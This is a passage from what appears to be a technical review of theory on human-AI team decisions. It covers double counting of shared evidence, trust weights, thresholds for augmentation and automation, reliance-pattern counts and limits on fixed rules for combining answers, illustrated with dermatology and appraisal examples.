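The yes-or-no model of Kong and colleagues behaves the same way. The region of complementarity closes only at full overlap when both answers are equally likely beforehand, and it closes earlier when one answer is somewhat more likely. They also prove that if the human alone or the AI alone does at least as well as a team with correlation neglect when the odds are even, the same holds for any other odds. For example, if the capabilities and the overlap are the same, a test for a rare disease leaves less room for complementarity than a question with two equally likely answers.

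### Three patterns as the AI improves

Amin and colleagues illustrate the model with a prior and human evidence that each have a precision of 1. The human alone then has a loss of 0.500, and the overlap limit is 0.75. The effect of improving the AI depends on the overlap.

At an overlap of 0.45, the team does best until the AI's capability reaches about 1.55, after which the AI alone does best. The AI has to be far more capable than the person before it outperforms the team, because more than half of what it contributes is new and the team benefits from that too.

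At an overlap of 0.67, the human alone does best until the AI's capability reaches 0.68. The team does best from there up to about 1.10, and the AI alone does best beyond that. The table gives the losses at one point in each stage, along with the loss of an ideal user with the same AI.

| AI's capability | Human alone | AI alone | Team with correlation neglect | Ideal user with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
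| 0.3 | **0.500** | 0.769 | 0.511 | 0.491 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.526 | **0.488** | 0.462 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | **0.435** | 0.463 | 0.427 |

(Bold marks the best of the three performances, leaving out the ideal user.)

In the first row, the person expects the AI to lower their loss from 0.500 to 1/2.3, or 0.435, but it raises the loss to 0.511. Since this person believes the AI is helping, asking users whether they find it useful would not reveal the problem.

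The table also shows that a person can misuse an AI more even as it becomes more useful. As the AI's capability rises from 0.3 to 1.3, its marginal value increases from 0.009 to 0.073, while the behavioural penalty increases from 0.020 to 0.036. The person benefits from the better AI, but the AI's own loss falls much faster than the team's.

At an overlap of 0.85, the team is never the best choice. The human alone does best until the AI's capability reaches 1, and the AI alone does best after that. At a capability of 1, each has a loss of 0.500 and the team has a loss of 0.522. No AI with this overlap can help this person. It would need a capability above 1.4, but at 1.18 it already has all of the person's cues, and acquiring more cues would lower the overlap.

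Amin and colleagues plot these cases on a phase diagram, with AI capability on the horizontal axis and overlap on the vertical axis. The team does best in the lower left. The automation threshold bounds that region on the right. This curve starts far to the right near zero overlap and bends left as overlap rises. The human does best in a wedge in the upper left. The wedge's lower edge, the augmentation threshold, is a straight line that starts at an overlap of one half, where the AI has almost no capability, and rises to meet the automation threshold at a capability of 1 and an overlap of 0.75. Above that point, a vertical line at a capability of 1 separates the human-best region from the automation regime, which fills the right-hand side of the diagram.

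An AI that improves at a constant overlap moves straight across this diagram from left to right. Amin and colleagues recommend that developers also try to move it downwards, by training it to predict what people miss. For the appraiser, this works better than adding capability. Raising the AI from 9 cues to 12, the most it can have at the same overlap, lowers the team's loss from 0.102 to 0.087. Keeping the AI at 9 cues but replacing the 3 shared ones with new ones lowers the loss to 0.071, even though the AI is no more accurate.

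Kong and colleagues draw a deployment rule from the diagram, which is to hide the AI's answer when the human alone does best, show it when the team does best, and let the AI decide when it does best alone. The rule is right for people who will always double count, but hiding a weak AI's answer also loses any information it could have added. In the first row of the table, an ideal user gains a little even from an AI with a capability of 0.3, so teaching people about the overlap, if it worked, would be better than hiding the answer.

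Overlap may be well below one half in practice. Kong and colleagues used records of online workers answering multiple-choice questions to estimate an overlap of 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model from Meta. By subject, it was about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning. At these levels, double counting alone cannot make an AI harmful, however weak the AI is. But these estimates are for crowd workers on exam questions, and the overlap could easily be much higher between a radiologist and a program that read the same scan.

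### Whether automation is inevitable

Amin and colleagues conclude that "automation is inevitable" as AI improves, because the automation threshold is finite whenever there is any overlap. But the AI's capability also has an upper limit in their model. The AI cannot share more cues with a person than the person has, so λτ_A cannot exceed τ_H, which limits τ_A to τ_H/λ. At an overlap of one half, the AI can be at most twice as capable as the person.

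Kong and colleagues repeat the claim but account for this cap. They show that the automation threshold lies below the cap at any overlap between zero and one. At an overlap of one half and even odds, the AI overtakes the team when it is 1.62 times as capable as the person. At the cap, where the AI is twice as capable, it has all of the person's cues, so even an ideal user can only match it.

This answer works only if the AI can obtain everything the person knows. In the version by Kong and colleagues, it can, because the AI draws its cues at random from the whole pool. In the original version, Amin and colleagues divide the pool into cues the AI can access, such as historical records and test results, and cues it cannot, such as some physical observations a person makes on the spot. If the person has any inaccessible cues, the AI's capability stays below the cap and may also stay below the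 automation threshold.

How much of the person's evidence the AI must be able to reach follows from the paper's definitions. Let r be the share of the person's cues that the AI can ever obtain. An AI that has obtained every cue within its reach shares evidence with a precision of rτ_H with the person. If the overlap is at its stable value, λ, this shared precision is also λτ_A, so the AI's highest possible capability is rτ_H/λ. With a flat prior, the automation threshold simplifies to τ_H(1 + √(1 + 8λ))/(4λ). The AI can pass the threshold only if

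r > (1 + √(1 + 8λ)) / 4

At an overlap of one half, the right-hand side is about 0.81, so the AI alone can overtake the team only if it can obtain more than 81 per cent of the person's evidence. The required share is 59 per cent at an overlap of 0.1 and 97 per cent at an overlap of 0.9. A prior that carries some information lowers the required share. If the prior is as precise as the person's evidence, the share at an overlap of one half falls from 81 to 71 per cent.

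A small amount of evidence that the AI can't obtain can determine which outcome occurs. In the earlier example, an AI could obtain 1,000 cues about a medical question, and a doctor has 300 of them. Suppose the doctor also has some cues from touch that no AI can obtain. The prior is flat, and the doctor ignores the overlap of 0.3.

| Doctor's cues from touch | Share of the doctor's cues the AI can obtain | Cues the AI needs to overtake the team |
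|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 711 |
| 100 | 75% | 948 |
| 150 | 67% | It never does |

In the last row, an AI that has used all 1,000 of its cues has a loss of 0.00100. The doctor who uses it has a slightly lower loss, 0.00098, despite counting 300 of those cues twice.

This formula assumes that the overlap stays stable, which is doubtful. Even without that assumption, the condition on c implies that the AI alone cannot beat the team while it has less than half of the person's cues, however much else it has learned. This applies to people who give the AI's evidence full weight. Someone who discounts it heavily can fall behind a strong AI even if the two share no evidence. The model therefore does not establish that automation is inevitable, because the outcome depends on how much of the person's evidence the AI can eventually obtain. That amount could change as hospitals add new sensors and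 recordings.

Double counting also cannot put the AI far ahead of the team. The formula treats the person and the AI alike, so the limits on impairment apply here too. The team's loss is at most 12.5 per cent above the AI's, and on yes-or-no questions with even odds its accuracy is at most about 1.4 percentage points lower. GPT-4o scored 3.3 points higher than the online workers who used it. The questions were multiple-choice, so the comparison is rough, but a gap that large suggests the workers were doing something other than double counting. Kong and colleagues found that the workers gave the AI's answers far too little weight.

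Amin and colleagues say the claim holds only if people go on using the AI imperfectly. Without the person's mistake, the model has no automation regime. They suggest that training, or an interface that separates new evidence from familiar evidence, could raise the automation threshold. They leave for later work the possibility that people learn from experience how the AI's evidence depends on their own.

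The model of Kong and colleagues allows for partial learning, in which a person is aware of some of the overlap. With an overlap of one half and even odds, once the AI's capability passes 1.62 times the person's, the AI alone does better than a person who uses it and ignores the overlap. This threshold rises to 1.69 if the person perceives half of the overlap and to 1.86 if they perceive nine tenths. If the AI can eventually obtain everything the person knows, partial learning only delays automation. But if it can obtain only 90 per cent of the person's cues, its capability stops at 1.8 times the person's, and a person who perceives nine tenths of the overlap will always do better with the AI than the AI does alone.

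## Theory: how trust in the AI moves the boundaries

A person can misuse an AI's answer by double counting, or by giving the answer too little or too much weight. Kong and colleagues' model of yes-or-no decisions includes both mistakes. It describes a person by two numbers, one for how much of the overlap the person notices and one for how much the person trusts the AI.

### Adding up log-odds

The log-odds of "yes" are the logarithm of its odds. They are zero at even odds, positive if "yes" is more likely and negative if "no" is. Multiplying odds is the same as adding log-odds, so a person who takes two sources to be independent adds their log-odds. If the two answers were equally likely beforehand, the person says "yes" when the total is positive.

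Suppose the person's own evidence gives log-odds of ℓ_H and the AI reports log-odds of ℓ_A. Someone who ignores the overlap decides by the sign of

ℓ_H + βℓ_A

where β is trust. At a trust of 1 the AI's report counts in full. If a dermatologist's own examination puts the odds of malignancy at 4 to 1 and the program puts them at 1 to 9, the combined odds are 4 to 9, and the dermatologist answers "benign". At a trust of 0.5 the program's log-odds count for half, which turns 1 to 9 into 1 to 3. The combined odds are now 4 to 3, and the answer is "malignant".

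Low trust in this sense differs from a belief that the AI is weak. A weak AI that is well calibrated, so that its 90 per cent forecasts come true 90 per cent of the time, will mostly report probabilities near 50 per cent. Its weakness already shows in its reports, and on the rare occasion when it reports 90 per cent, a good reasoner should take the number at face value. Kong and colleagues therefore treat trust as a discount that people apply after they have updated. A person with a trust below 1 acts as if the AI's reports were too extreme. (In the earlier model of Amin and colleagues, the AI reports a bare estimate, such as a price, and the person has to supply its weight. There, a wrong belief about the AI's capability would do the same work as trust.)

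The full rule also includes awareness, α, which runs from 0 for a person who ignores the overlap to 1 for a person who sees all of it. The person decides by the sign of w_H ℓ_H + w_A ℓ_A, with the weights

w_H = (τ_H − αλτ_A) / (τ_H − α²λ²τ_A)

w_A = β × τ_H(1 − αλ) / (τ_H − α²λ²τ_A)

The ideal user has an awareness of 1 and a trust of 1. For anyone else, accuracy is Φ(r), where Φ(r) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below r standard deviations above its mean, and

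r = (w_H τ_H + w_A τ_A) / √(2(w_H² τ_H + w_A² τ_A + 2λ w_H w_A τ_A))

The top of the fraction is the average strength of the combined evidence for the right answer, and the bottom is how much that strength varies from case to case. Shared evidence enters through the last term, which makes the total vary more without making it right more often.

### How trust changes the two thresholds

For people who ignore the overlap, the formula gives an augmentation threshold and an automation threshold:

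τ_aug = τ_H(β + 2λ − 2) / β

τ_auto = τ_H[2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ)] / (4βλ)

Both thresholds rise with trust. The table gives them as multiples of the person's own capability.

| Trust | Overlap above which a weak AI does harm | Augmentation threshold at an overlap of 0.9 | Automation threshold at an overlap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 1.72 |

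A more trusting person therefore needs a better AI before its help improves their decisions, but the AI also has to be better before it outperforms the team on its own.

Counting cues explains why the overlap in the second column is 1 − β/2. A weighted set of cues is worth as many equally weighted cues as the square of its total weight divided by the sum of its squared weights. Suppose a person has n cues, each with a weight of 1, and the AI supplies one more with a weight of β. If the cue is new, the set is worth (n + β)²/(n + β²), which for large n is about n + 2β − β². If the person already had the cue, the set is worth about n − β². At a trust of 1, a new cue therefore adds 1 and a familiar one subtracts 1. At a trust of 0.5, the amounts are 0.75 and 0.25. Halving trust loses a quarter of the benefit but avoids three quarters of the harm, so an AI that gets little trust has to be mostly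 redundant before it hurts.

That arithmetic applies to a weak AI, whose few cues barely change the total. A strong AI may have most of the evidence, and discounting it gives too much weight to the person's weaker evidence. If the two share no evidence, a team with a trust β of at least 0.5 always beats the AI alone. Below 0.5, the AI alone does better once its capability passes τ_H/(1 − 2β). For the online workers in Kong and colleagues' data, whose trust was about 0.29, that threshold would be 2.3 times their own capability.

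The next table applies the accuracy formula to two AIs. The person has a capability of 1, scores 76.0 per cent alone and ignores the overlap.

| | Weak, redundant AI (capability 0.3, overlap 0.9) | Strong AI (capability 3, overlap 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 65.1% | 89.0% |
| Team, trust 0.25 | 76.0% | 84.5% |
| Team, trust 0.5 | 75.8% | 87.6% |
| Team, trust 1 | 75.1% | 89.3% |
| Team, trust 1.5 | 74.2% | 89.6% |
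| Ideal user with the AI | 76.1% | 89.6% |

Kong and colleagues call trust a "double-edged lever", but lowering it can reduce accuracy more than it improves it. Cutting trust from 1 to 0.25 recovers 0.9 percentage points of accuracy with the weak AI and loses 4.8 with the strong one. The possible gain is small because double counting at full trust lowers accuracy by at most about 1.4 points.

Excessive trust has no such limit. At an overlap of 0.9 and a trust of 3, the most harmful AI lowers this person's accuracy from 76.0 to 71.7 per cent. Someone with unlimited trust copies the AI, however bad it is.

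Improving the AI can also make the team less accurate. This happens whenever overlap is above 1 − β/2 and the AI is still weak, because most of the evidence the improvement adds is evidence the person already has and will count twice. At an overlap of 0.9 and full trust, raising the AI's capability from 0.10 to 0.29 of the person's lowers the team's accuracy from 75.4 to 75.1 per cent. Further improvement raises accuracy again, and the team matches the unaided person when the AI's capability reaches 0.80 of the person's.

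### Dividing up the lost accuracy

Kong and colleagues split the accuracy gap between a real person and the ideal user into two parts. The undertrust cost is the accuracy the person would gain if their trust were 1 and their awareness of the overlap stayed the same. The correlation-neglect cost is the rest of the gap.

For the strong AI in the table and a person with a trust of 0.5, the total loss is 2.08 points, of which undertrust accounts for 1.70 and correlation neglect for 0.38. For the weak AI and the same person, correlation neglect adds 0.97 points to the loss, but the undertrust cost is −0.74 because raising trust to 1 would make the decisions worse. Kong and colleagues prove that the undertrust cost can't be negative when trust is at most 1 and the AI is at least as capable as the person. With a weaker AI it can be negative, which makes "cost" a misleading name.

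A trust of 1 is thus the wrong target for people who ignore the overlap. Their best level of trust follows from the weights above:

β = τ_H(1 − λ) / (τ_H − λτ_A)

This level of trust is 0.14 for the weak AI and 2 for the strong one. Only the sign of the total affects the decision, so a person with exactly this trust decides as the ideal user would, while still believing that the two sources are independent. A hospital that knew the overlap could in principle tell its doctors how heavily to weigh the program without teaching them about shared evidence.

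It also means that someone who trusts a weak AI too much may give the same answers in every case as someone who overlooks the overlap. To tell the two mistakes apart, Kong and colleagues compare how people treat two AIs with different overlaps, since only a person who notices overlap will adjust for it.

Their remedy for the undertrust cost is to calibrate people's trust, and their remedy for the correlation-neglect cost is to train the AI to supply what people lack. But the sizes of the costs are a poor guide to which remedy to try first. For the person with a trust of 0.5 and the strong AI, fixing trust gains 1.7 points. Removing the overlap while keeping the AI equally capable would gain 3.4 points. This is far more than the 0.38 points attributed to correlation neglect in the split, because new evidence also raises what an ideal user could achieve.

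*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers an earlier split, which starts from how often people side with the AI when they disagree with it. Suppose a dermatologist and a program disagree about 100 photographs. The program is right on 54 of the 60 sharp ones and 10 of the 40 blurred ones, and the dermatologist is right on the rest. Following the program on every sharp photograph and no blurred one gives 84 right answers. A dermatologist who sides with the program only 40 times can expect at most 68, by choosing only sharp ones. If the 40 are 30 sharp and 10 blurred, the expected score is 55. The drop from 84 to 68 is the reliance loss, caused by following the program too rarely, and the drop from 68 to 55 is the discrimination loss, caused by following it in the wrong cases.

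Kong and colleagues match trust to the reliance loss and awareness to the discrimination loss. The match is loose because a person who overlooks the overlap may also follow the AI too often or too rarely. Guo and colleagues offer more useful remedies for people. If someone misjudges how often the AI is right, they suggest showing its accuracy on past cases. If someone knows its accuracy but still relies on it in the wrong cases, they suggest better incentives, clearer displays or interfaces that make the person think before accepting an answer.

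Kong and colleagues' two remedies can also work against each other, because people may come to distrust an AI that has learned to differ from them. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026; a different Amin) models a person who ignores the AI when confident. When unsure, the person follows it with a probability equal to how often it has agreed with their confident judgments. Suppose the person is right in 60 per cent of the unsure cases and the AI in 90 per cent. The team then gets 87 per cent of the unsure cases right if the AI has agreed with 90 per cent of the person's confident judgments, but 78 per cent if it has agreed with only 60 per cent of them.

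The proposed solution is to train two AIs, one to agree with people where they are confident and one to correct them where they are not, and to switch between the two. In tests that combined this model of behaviour with real data on people's accuracy and confidence in labelling images, switching raised team accuracy by up to 9 per cent over a standard AI. People's gain in trust was assumed in these tests. An AI that earns trust by agreeing with confident judgments will also agree with confident mistakes, which seems a serious drawback in a clinic.

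### Why the yes-or-no model leaves more room for complementarity

In the squared-error model of Amin and colleagues, complementarity disappears when overlap exceeds a limit, which is below 1 whenever the prior carries any information. In the newer model, with even odds, complementarity remains possible until overlap reaches 1, however much the person trusts the AI.

The case of an equally capable person and AI shows why. An ideal user gives both sources a weight of 1/(1 + λ), while a person with full trust who ignores the overlap gives both a weight of 1. This person's total is too large but has the same sign as the ideal user's, so their yes-or-no decisions are ideal, and they always gain from an equally capable AI that knows something new. In the squared-error model, this person also weighs the two sources correctly against each other. Their only mistake is to give both too much weight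 against the prior, but in this model the size of that mistake matters.

If an AI only repeats the appraiser's four cues, the appraiser moves too far from the street average, and the expected squared error rises from 0.200 to 0.210. The overlap limit for this appraiser is 0.90. If the street average carried only as much information as a tenth of a cue, instead of a whole one, moving too far from it would do less harm, and the limit would be 0.99. With a flat prior, the limit reaches 1, as in the newer model.

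The extra room makes little practical difference. At an overlap of 0.95, a person and an AI that each score 76.0 per cent alone would score 76.3 per cent together, a gain that most experiments are too small to detect.

Computer scientists had found the same contrast in the naive Bayes classifier, a program that treats every piece of evidence as independent. Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, showed that its probabilities are optimal under squared error only if the evidence is independent, but that its classifications can be optimal even when the evidence is far from independent. The classifier was more accurate than a leading decision-tree program on 19 of 28 real data sets and less accurate on the other 9, although many of the sets contained clearly dependent evidence.

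Double counting can still change the answer when clues conflict. Suppose one clue favours malignancy by 3 to 1 and another favours a benign lesion by 5 to 1. The odds of malignancy are 3 to 5, but if the program repeats the first clue and the dermatologist counts it again, they become 9 to 5. Double counting can also change the answer when the prior odds are uneven. If one patient in 100 has a disease and a test result favours it by 20 to 1, the odds are 20 to 99 and the patient is probably healthy. Counting the result twice gives 400 to 99. With even prior odds, the same mistake would have turned 20 to 1 into 400 to 1 without changing the answer.

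Even then, the mistake matters if the doctor reports a probability. Odds of 20 to 1 are a probability of 95 per cent, and odds of 400 to 1 are 99.75 per cent. Under log loss, which Kong and colleagues suggest for such reports, reporting the second figure when the first is correct raises the doctor's expected loss by half, from 0.19 to 0.29. A colleague who relies on the report might skip a confirmatory test that a 5 per cent chance of error would have justified.

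## Theory: conditions stated in terms of errors and disagreements

The thresholds in the Bayesian models depend on how much weight a person gives to each source of evidence, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers can much more easily record whether the person, the AI and the final decision were right. Several results depend only on these records, so they hold whether the person decides by Bayes' rule, by habit or at random.

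### Counting reliance patterns

Suppose a dermatologist judges each photograph, sees the program's answer, and then makes a final decision. The first judgment, the program's answer and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Campagner and colleagues call these reliance patterns and write each as a three-digit code in that order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

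When the two disagree, the dermatologist can override the program or switch to its answer. An override is good if the program was wrong (101) and bad if the program was right (010). A switch is good if the first judgment was wrong (011) and bad if it was right (100). The table gives invented counts for three dermatologists who each judge the same 100 photographs. Each dermatologist's first judgment is right on 74 photographs, and the program is right on 78.

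| Pattern | What happened | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Both right, final decision right | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| 110 | Both right, final decision wrong | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 101 | Good override | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 010 | Bad override | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| 011 | Good switch | 12 | 11 | 6 |
| 100 | Bad switch | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 001 | Both wrong, final decision right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 000 | Both wrong, final decision wrong | 7 | 7 | 7 |
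| | **Team's right answers** | **81** | **76** | **71** |

The team's right answers are the patterns that end in 1, and the human's are those that start with 1. Patterns 101 and 111 are in both groups, so they cancel out when one total is subtracted from the other. What remains is the number of wrong judgments the dermatologist put right, minus the number of right judgments the dermatologist spoiled. The comparison with the AI works the same way. If each code stands for the number of cases with that pattern, the four outcomes become:

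- Augmentation: 011 + 001 > 100 + 110
- Impairment: 011 + 001 < 100 + 110
- Complementarity: 011 + 001 > 100 + 110 and 101 + 001 > 010 + 110
- Automation: 010 + 110 > 101 + 001 and 010 + 011 > 101 + 100

Dermatologist A does better with the program than without it (13 against 6) and better than the program alone (11 against 8), which is complementarity. B does better with the program than without it (12 against 10) but worse than the program alone (7 against 9), which is augmentation in the automation regime. C is also in the automation regime but does worse with the program than without it (7 against 10), which is impairment. All three started with equally good judgments and had the same program, so their outcomes differ only because they settled the 32 disagreements differently.

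Campagner and colleagues state the general condition for complementarity in a slightly different form:

101 − 010 > 110 − 001

011 − 100 > 110 − 001

The left-hand sides are the number of good overrides minus bad ones and the number of good switches minus bad ones. The right-hand side is the net number of right answers lost when the person abandons an answer that they and the AI both gave. For A, the left-hand sides are 4 and 8, and the right-hand side is 1.

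If the final decision always keeps an answer that the person and the AI share, the right-hand side is zero. Complementarity then holds exactly when good overrides outnumber bad ones and good switches outnumber bad ones. Campagner and colleagues call these two requirements Human Correction and Algorithmic Correction. They added the general version after finding a clinical study in which doctors often departed from answers they shared with the AI, and still outperformed both the AI and their own unaided decisions.

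These conditions restate the outcome in parts that a hospital can count. The counts, like complementarity itself, are available only after the fact, so they do not predict the outcome. Campagner and colleagues overstate their result when they call synergy "empirically predictable" from the patterns, because the conditions only rearrange a subtraction. A prediction would need something measurable beforehand, such as whether a doctor feels more confident when right than when wrong. They suggest that this kind of self-knowledge can lead to good overrides, but their theorems do not depend on it.

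The counts also use the person's first judgment to measure how the person performs alone. A doctor who expects the program's answer may take less care over that judgment than one working without the program, and the AI would then get credit for improvements that a second look would have produced anyway.

### When one party is stronger

If the program is more accurate than the dermatologist, the team only has to beat the program to achieve complementarity. Campagner and colleagues prove that it does so exactly when good overrides outnumber bad ones, provided the final decision follows any answer the two share. If the dermatologist is more accurate, the condition is that good switches outnumber bad ones. In both cases, the team must usually be right when it sides with the weaker party.

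This makes complementarity easier to check. A hospital that already knows its program is more accurate than its doctors needs to establish the true diagnosis only for patients whose doctor overrode the program. It can then see whether the doctor was right in more than half of those cases.

The threshold of one half applies only to accuracy, which counts all errors equally. Suppose a missed cancer carries a penalty of 10 and a false alarm a penalty of 1. Changing the program's "malignant" to "benign" then lowers the expected penalty only if the doctor is right in more than 10 of 11 such changes. Changing "benign" to "malignant" lowers it if the doctor is right in more than 1 of 11.

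The conditions can also be stated as a single target for all disagreements together. The team must settle a larger share of them correctly than the stronger party would alone. In the example, the program is right in 18 of the 32 disagreements (56 per cent), and dermatologist A settles 22 of them correctly (69 per cent). The target rises as the gap in accuracy between the two parties widens. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that on most of its data sets, including tests of reading, science and factual knowledge, cases where only the AI was right clearly outnumbered cases where only the human was.

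A person can respond sensibly to most of an AI's advice and still do worse than the AI. Suppose the AI is right in 30 of its 36 disagreements with a doctor, and the doctor accepts two thirds of its correct advice and rejects two thirds of its wrong advice. The doctor decides 24 of these cases correctly, but copying the AI would have given 30 correct decisions. Researchers often call this behaviour "appropriate reliance", and Campagner and colleagues show that it guarantees complementarity only under further conditions.

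They also describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. That may well happen, but a shortage of good overrides is weak evidence for it. The doctor who settles two thirds of disagreements correctly passes the test when the program is right in 18 of 32 and fails when it is right in 30 of 36, without becoming more deferential.

The classic example of a good override comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinical judgment with statistical formulas in a 1954 book. A formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction. Researchers now use "broken leg" for any case in which a person rightly overrules a formula.

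Broken-leg cases alone are not enough for complementarity, because people also see them where there are none. Suppose a program errs on 5 photographs in 100 and a dermatologist corrects 4 of those errors. To do better than the program alone, the dermatologist can wrongly override at most 3 of its 95 right answers. If the program erred on only 2 photographs and the dermatologist corrected both, two wrong overrides would cancel the gain.

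### Fixed rules for combining answers

So far the person has been free to treat each case differently. Some teams combine answers by a rule that treats all cases alike, and theorists have proved limits on what such rules can do.

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, divide cases into types, such as patients with early and advanced disease. The human and the algorithm each have an expected loss for each type. They assume that the team's loss for each type is a weighted average of these two losses. In their example, doctors and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease, and the two types of patient are equally common.

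| | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Weight on doctor | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The team does better than both because it relies mostly on the algorithm for type 1 and mostly on the doctor for type 2. If the weight were the same for both types, the team's average loss would be between 0.75 and 0.50 (halfway, for a weight of 0.5), so a constant weight can never produce complementarity. Complementarity is also impossible if one party is at least as good as the other on every type.

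If h and a are the losses of the human and the algorithm on a given type and w is the weight on the human, the team improves on the algorithm by w(a − h). The average of this product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. When the algorithm is the better party overall, complementarity therefore requires

Cov(w, a − h) > (H − A) × average w

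where H and A are the average losses of the human and the algorithm. The left-hand side is large if the team gives the human more weight on the types where the algorithm does comparatively badly. In the example, it is 0.175 and the right-hand side is 0.125. The difference, 0.05, is the team's gain over the algorithm.

A team can do better than either party alone even when both find the same cases hard. Donahue and colleagues give another example in which both do worse on type 1, with losses of 1.48 for the doctor and 0.53 for the algorithm, against 0.02 and 0.47 on type 2. With the same weights as before, the team's average loss is again 0.45. The team benefits because the doctor does worse than the algorithm on type 1 but better on type 2.

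In the table, adding the algorithm helps type 1 patients but raises the loss for type 2 patients from 0.35 to 0.46. Donahue and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no team with complementarity can improve on the human alone for every type. The algorithm would have to be better than the human on every type, and then no team could beat the algorithm. If the types correspond to social groups, a hospital may prefer, for fairness, a smaller overall gain that leaves no group worse off.

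The result on constant weights is easy to misapply because the weights average losses, not predictions. Suppose an appraiser values every house $20,000 too high and an AI values every house $20,000 too low. Averaging their estimates with a constant weight of one half gives the exact value every time, which is perfect complementarity. The team's loss is outside the range that Donahue and colleagues assume.

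To explore when this kind of averaging works, Ferrario trained a program to predict Californian house prices and added artificial human estimates. A fixed weighted average was more accurate than both the human and the program only if the human's estimates differed from the program's in the right direction and by a large enough amount. For example, suppose the program's estimate is 20,000 dollars too high on every house. If an appraiser's estimates are 10,000 dollars lower than the program's, averaging the two is less accurate than using the appraiser's alone. If they are 30,000 dollars lower, giving the appraiser two thirds of the weight removes the error.

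Fixed rules can also produce complementarity on yes-or-no questions, but the same rule can greatly reduce accuracy when the mix of cases changes. Under a rule that Campagner and colleagues call diagnostic skepticism, the final answer is "malignant" only if both parties give that answer. Suppose each party is right 80 per cent of the time on both malignant and benign lesions, and their errors are independent within each kind of lesion. If one lesion in ten is malignant, the rule is right 92.8 per cent of the time. If nine in ten are malignant, it is right only 67.2 per cent of the time, worse than either party alone.

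### The no-free-lunch theorem

A rule that uses each party's probability in each case might seem safer than one that uses bare answers. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that it is not safe either. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

- The question has two possible answers, and the measure is accuracy.
- Each party gives a calibrated probability for each case.
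- The rule sees only those probabilities and always gives the same answer to the same combination.
- Nothing else is known about how the parties' forecasts relate to each other or to the truth.

They call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the worst party, whatever the situation. This is a much weaker requirement than complementarity, but the only rules that meet it follow the same party in essentially every case. The one real exception is that a rule may follow another party whose forecast is exactly 0 or 100 per cent, because a calibrated forecast at either extreme is never wrong.

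In an example based on the construction in their proof, a dermatologist and a program each give a probability that a lesion is malignant. The rule averages the two probabilities and classifies the lesion as malignant if the average is above 50 per cent.

| Photographs | Truth | Dermatologist | Program | Who is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Benign | 90% | 40% | Dermatologist, averaging rule |
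| 3 | Benign | 40% | 90% | Program, averaging rule |
| 2 | Malignant | 100% | 40% | Program |
| 2 | Malignant | 40% | 100% | Dermatologist |
| 27 | Malignant | 90% | 100% | Nobody |
| 27 | Malignant | 100% | 90% | Nobody |

Both parties are perfectly calibrated. When the dermatologist says 90 per cent, for example, 27 of the 30 lesions are malignant. Each makes 5 errors in the 64 cases, but the averaging rule makes 6. It fails because lesions given a combination of 90 and 40 per cent are always benign, which neither party could learn from its own record. Someone with a record of both sets of forecasts and the true diagnoses could learn to answer "benign" to that combination and would make no errors.

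The theorem therefore shows that good calibration cannot guarantee complementarity, and that a guarantee needs either independent forecasts or data on how the two parties' forecasts vary together. It does not show that complementarity is impossible or even rare. Campagner and colleagues describe the theorem as a result about rules that consider only overall accuracy. This understates it, because the rule in the theorem can respond to each party's confidence case by case. But the rule cannot use the photograph itself, so a dermatologist who discounts the program's answer because the photograph is blurred is using information outside the theorem.

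The choice of measure also matters. Under squared error, averaging the two probabilities never gives a larger error than the worse party's, so the lower standard is easy to meet. Peng and colleagues leave open whether complementarity can be guaranteed under other measures, and whether the theorem extends to questions with more than two answers.

The exception for certainty suggests a cautious way to divide the work, in which one party decides and the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes. Meehl's broken-leg example fits this arrangement well, because someone who has seen that a man's leg is in a cast can be almost certain that he won't go to the cinema that evening.

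### Error correlation and the accuracy gap

Even a team that settles every disagreement correctly can gain only from cases in which one party is right and the other wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, express the number of such cases through the covariance of the two parties' errors. This is the share of cases that both get wrong, minus the share that both would get wrong if their errors were independent. If the human's accuracy is p, the AI's is q and the covariance is C, then

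Share where only the human is right = p(1 − q) − C

Share where only the AI is right = q(1 − p) − C

When a team chooses between a person's answer and an AI's, the most it can gain over its better member is the share of questions that only the less accurate member gets right. Shi and colleagues compared the majority answers of groups of three people with those of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 3,957 questions related to AI safety. The groups scored 62.5 per cent and Sonnet scored 65.3 per cent. On 12.7 per cent of the questions, only the groups were right, so a team that always chose the right answer when either had it would have scored 78.0 per cent. If the errors had been independent, with the same two accuracies, the possible gain would have been 21.7 points instead of 12.7.

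How much correlation a team can tolerate depends on how far apart its members are in accuracy. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, analysed this for a statistical model that combines the answers and confidence of two parties. In the model, each party gives every possible answer a noisy score. Its discrimination, d, is how much higher the right answer scores on average than a wrong one, measured in standard deviations of the noise. If ρ is the correlation between the noise in the human's scores and the machine's, the squared discrimination of the pair is

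(d_H² + d_M² − 2ρ d_H d_M) / (1 − ρ²)

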